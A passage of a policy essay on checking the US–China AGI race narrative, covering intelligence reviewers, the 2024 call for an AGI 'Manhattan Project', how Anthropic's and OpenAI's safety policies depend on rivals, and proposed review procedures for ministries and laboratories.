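| National Intelligence Council | China's aims, and whether it would match restraint | Few staff, and a Director who also runs AI policy |
| CIA Red Cell | Whether the first AGI would bring lasting dominance | It is unclear whether it still works in its old form |
| Congressional commission | All six, in public hearings | Party leaders usually choose the members |
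| UK Joint Intelligence Organisation | China's aims | It shares much of its evidence with American agencies |
| UK Office of Net Assessment and Challenge | Military advantage from AI | It works for one minister |
| UK AI Security Institute | The gap between models, and control over them | Testing models says little about Beijing's plans |

An advantage of a congressional commission is that the Director of National Intelligence cannot dismiss its members. Lillis and colleagues expect the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, to remain the administration's leading voice on intelligence, so the CIA may also have more influence than the council.

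In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation drafts assessments for the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the heads of the agencies sit with senior officials from policy departments. Those officials know what ministers need, but they can also bring ministers' assumptions to the committee. Britain may find it easier to test the race narrative because few people expect it to build AGI first. But it depends on the United States for intelligence and access to the best models, so its ministers might hesitate to publish an awkward finding.

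### The 2024 call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

The U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission reports every year to Congress, whose party leaders appoint its 12 members. In November 2024, its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. It wanted the government to give multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project priority for supplies.

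The commission defined AGI, held hearings on Chinese technology and published its report, so critics could respond. But the report does not show that the commission tested this recommendation separately. The commission did not list the premises of the race, rate the evidence for each or publish a case against the proposal. Evidence that China is investing heavily in AI supports a general policy of competing with it, but the case for a crash programme also depends on the premises about a lasting advantage and control of the first AGI.

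One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, promoted the idea in the press. He was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the American armed forces. His interest was a good reason to have someone without a stake argue against the recommendation, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

The factual part of such a claim can be checked. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The commission could have asked the intelligence agencies whether China had such a project in 2024, and said what it would recommend if there was none.

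### Where laboratory policies depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The main reason, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the AI policy research centre GovAI, was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down while others did not. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

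The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes safeguards, rather than pauses, depend on what rivals do. If another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

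| Policy | Evidence about rivals it needs | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, on pausing | How capable rivals' models are, including unreleased ones, and whether rivals would continue during a pause | Anthropic's own leaders |
| OpenAI's, on lowering safeguards | What the rival's system can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much overall risk would change | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group |

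Outsiders can check OpenAI's condition more easily than Anthropic's, at least once the rival has released its system, because they can test both the system and its safeguards. The effect on overall risk is much more a matter of judgment. Anthropic's condition depends partly on models its rivals have not shown anyone, and on how those rivals would react to something that has not happened.

Because a company's estimate of its lead is uncertain, it needs to say whether the case for pausing or the case for continuing bears the burden of proof, as well as how long a lead is significant. Suppose it counts three months as a significant lead, and the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. If it pauses only when it is 90 per cent sure that it has a significant lead, it needs an estimated lead of about 6.8 months. If instead it continues only when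 it is 90 per cent sure that it lacks one, it must pause unless its estimate puts it almost a month behind.

A further danger is that several companies with similar policies will each overestimate the others and conclude that they have no lead, so that none of them pauses.

### Whether existing reviewers reach strategy

Most laboratory review bodies examine models and safeguards. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team looks for ways the company's methods for making models behave as intended could fail. The team reviewed the company's first sabotage risk report internally, and METR reviewed it externally, but neither was required to examine whether Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors were correct.

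The scaling policy also provides for external review and sets rules for choosing reviewers and giving them access. These rules are in the chapter on risk reports, while the commitments about competitors are in the appendix. A reviewer could therefore examine a risk report thoroughly without examining Anthropic's estimate of its lead.

OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can delay a release, so it could ask for evidence when managers cite a rival as a reason to hurry. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic has added a requirement to brief the trust regularly. The trust can raise questions of strategy, but it may hear only management's account of the competition unless someone offers it a different one.

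In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The evaluators will probably mainly examine models and safety work. But if the same organisation worked inside both companies, it could also compare their unreleased models and say which company was ahead, without showing either company the other's results. It could not do this for Chinese laboratories unless they let it in too.

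The voluntary accord that Trump and the technology companies signed that month calls for a board committee, internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company followed its own rules, but a company can follow them all and still act on a false assumption. Financial auditors do test some of the directors' assumptions, such as that the company can stay in business for the next year. An AI auditor could test claims about rivals similarly by asking what evidence supports them, how old it is and who inside the company disagrees.

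### A procedure for a ministry

Suppose a ministry wants money for a national AGI programme because China might get there first.

1. The finance department will not consider a request that cites a foreign lead in AI until a check has begun.
2. The ministry's most senior career official appoints six people within three working days. Two helped write the plan, two are officials from other departments, and two are outsiders, one who expects a race and one who doubts it. All declare their interests and have clearance to see the evidence behind the plan.
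3. The panel splits into two mixed groups of three, which list the plan's premises separately before comparing them.
4. Over the next two weeks, each member rates every premise privately, assuming the earlier ones are true. The panel then discusses the largest differences and picks out the load-bearing premises.
5. In another two weeks, two members write short counter-reports on the weakest of these. One argues that the threat is smaller than the plan assumes, and the other that it is larger.
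6. The minister answers each weak premise in writing within ten working days. The counter-reports and the reply go together to the parliamentary or congressional committee that oversees the ministry.
7. For two years, nobody may dismiss or demote a panel member without first giving that committee written reasons.
8. After six months, an official who did not work on the plan reports on the indicators, and the minister decides whether to continue.

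Separate lists also help the panel estimate how many premises it has missed. If one group lists 12 premises, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, biologists' method for counting animals gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The groups have found 16 between them, so about 4 are probably missing. The method assumes that the groups work independently and that all premises are equally easy to find. Colleagues who share a background will tend to miss the same premises, so the true total is probably higher.

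### A procedure for a laboratory

In a laboratory, the decision may be whether to continue training a model without a planned safeguard because a competitor is close behind.

1. Any proposal to weaken a safeguard or reject a pause because of a rival goes to the board's safety committee before it takes effect. Urgent security repairs can go ahead at once, with the check to follow.
2. The committee appoints an outside chair, two employees and two outside experts who disagree about the race. The employees should not report to the manager who made the proposal.
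3. Management states its claim in one sentence with a date and a probability, such as "there is a 70 per cent chance that this company will match our model by June".
4. The panel sees the evidence for the claim, together with the company's estimates from the past two years and how they turned out. It does not use the company's own model to judge them.
5. Management says what it would do if the lead were half as long as it thinks, and if it were twice as long.
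6. The panel reports within a week. The chief executive replies in writing within another week, and the committee reads both papers before it decides.
7. The company promises in writing that taking part will not affect anyone's job, pay or shares. An outside lawyer hears complaints.
8. Twice a year, the company publishes how often it relied on a claim about a rival, what it decided, and whether the claim came true. An outside evaluator checks the figures against the company's records.

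The promise about shares matters because employees may have much of their wealth in the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms.

The fifth step shows whether the rival is the real reason for the decision. If management would skip the safeguard whether the lead was three months, six months or a year, the decision doesn't depend on the size of the lead, and the company has to defend it on other grounds. If a longer lead would change management's mind, the panel should spend most of its week on the evidence for the estimated lead.
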